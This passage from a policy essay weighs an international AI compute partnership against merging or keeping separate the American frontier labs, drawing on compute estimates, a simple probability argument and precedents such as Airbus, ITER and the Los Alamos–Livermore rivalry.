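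The plan would also leave its members dependent on Washington. Abecassis and colleagues say in their notes that getting enough computing power means, in practice, getting American chips. The United Arab Emirates waited two years for approval to buy them in large quantities. The partnership would have some bargaining power, because the Netherlands makes the machines that produce advanced chips, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are essential to the supply chain. Belfield discusses a similar alliance without the United States but doubts its credibility, since the Asian members depend on American military protection.

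Past joint projects are encouraging mainly where technology moves slowly. Airbus, which began as a European consortium in 1970, first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. It had time to catch up because airlines keep buying a good design for decades. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor with partners including Europe, the United States and China, was supposed to start operating in 2016 but is now scheduled to begin research in 2034.

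A well-run partnership could probably build something like DeepSeek's models, and Abecassis and colleagues say it would be worthwhile even if it didn't lead the field. To reach the frontier, it would need several times the funding they describe and would have to spend it faster than any multinational science project has.

### One merged laboratory or several rivals?

Pooling compute is also the main attraction of merging the American laboratories. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100 chips, 2.6 times as many as OpenAI alone. Under the equation Mertens and colleagues fitted to test scores, that increase in compute would raise a score of 50% to about 58%. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so the merger would bring OpenAI's next model forward by around seven months.

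Merging laboratories would increase the compute available to each project only once, and much of that compute would still have to serve customers. A merger would also avoid some duplicated work. Companies keep their failed experiments secret, so three of them may each spend millions of dollars discovering that the same idea doesn't work.

The losses from the merger would be harder to count. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI kept building larger models with it and released ChatGPT in 2022, while Google was still holding back its own chatbot. If Google had been the only laboratory, the technology might have stayed in testing for years.

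Suppose three laboratories each have a 40% chance of choosing the right approach to the next important advance, and they choose independently. The chance that at least one gets it right is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ ≈ 78%

A single laboratory that backed one approach would have a 40% chance of success. The real difference is smaller, because companies copy one another and hire one another's staff, so their choices are far from independent. A merged laboratory could also run three competing teams, as Groves did with different ways of making bomb material. But its director would have to keep funding approaches that most senior colleagues considered mistaken, while a rival company could try them without anyone's permission.

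Comparison with rivals also shows how well a laboratory is doing, as it did when Meta released Llama 4. If every American researcher worked in the same laboratory, officials could compare its models only with older ones and with those from abroad. jhallard expects competition to weaken even without a formal merger. If the government favored one cooperative company, the others would struggle to compete with it for contracts and resources, and the favorite would slow down without their pressure.

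Merging the laboratories would, however, help the government keep its researchers, because no American competitor could hire them. The merger would also remove much of the competitive pressure that had made them work fast.

The United States faced this choice with nuclear weapons. By the early 1950s Los Alamos had no domestic competitor, and some scientists, led by Edward Teller, complained that it was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Livermore's first tests, in 1953, failed. In 1956 Teller offered the Navy a lighter and more powerful warhead than Los Alamos would promise, and the Navy planned its Polaris missile around it. Livermore delivered the warhead in 1960, although many of the early ones later proved unreliable.

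A state that nationalized several AI laboratories could keep two or three of them separate. It would give up most of the gain from pooled compute, and the laboratories would compete for the approval of one sponsor instead of millions of customers. The state would also have to keep paying for whichever one fell behind, as the United States did with Livermore after its failed nuclear tests, and resist merging the laboratories to save money.
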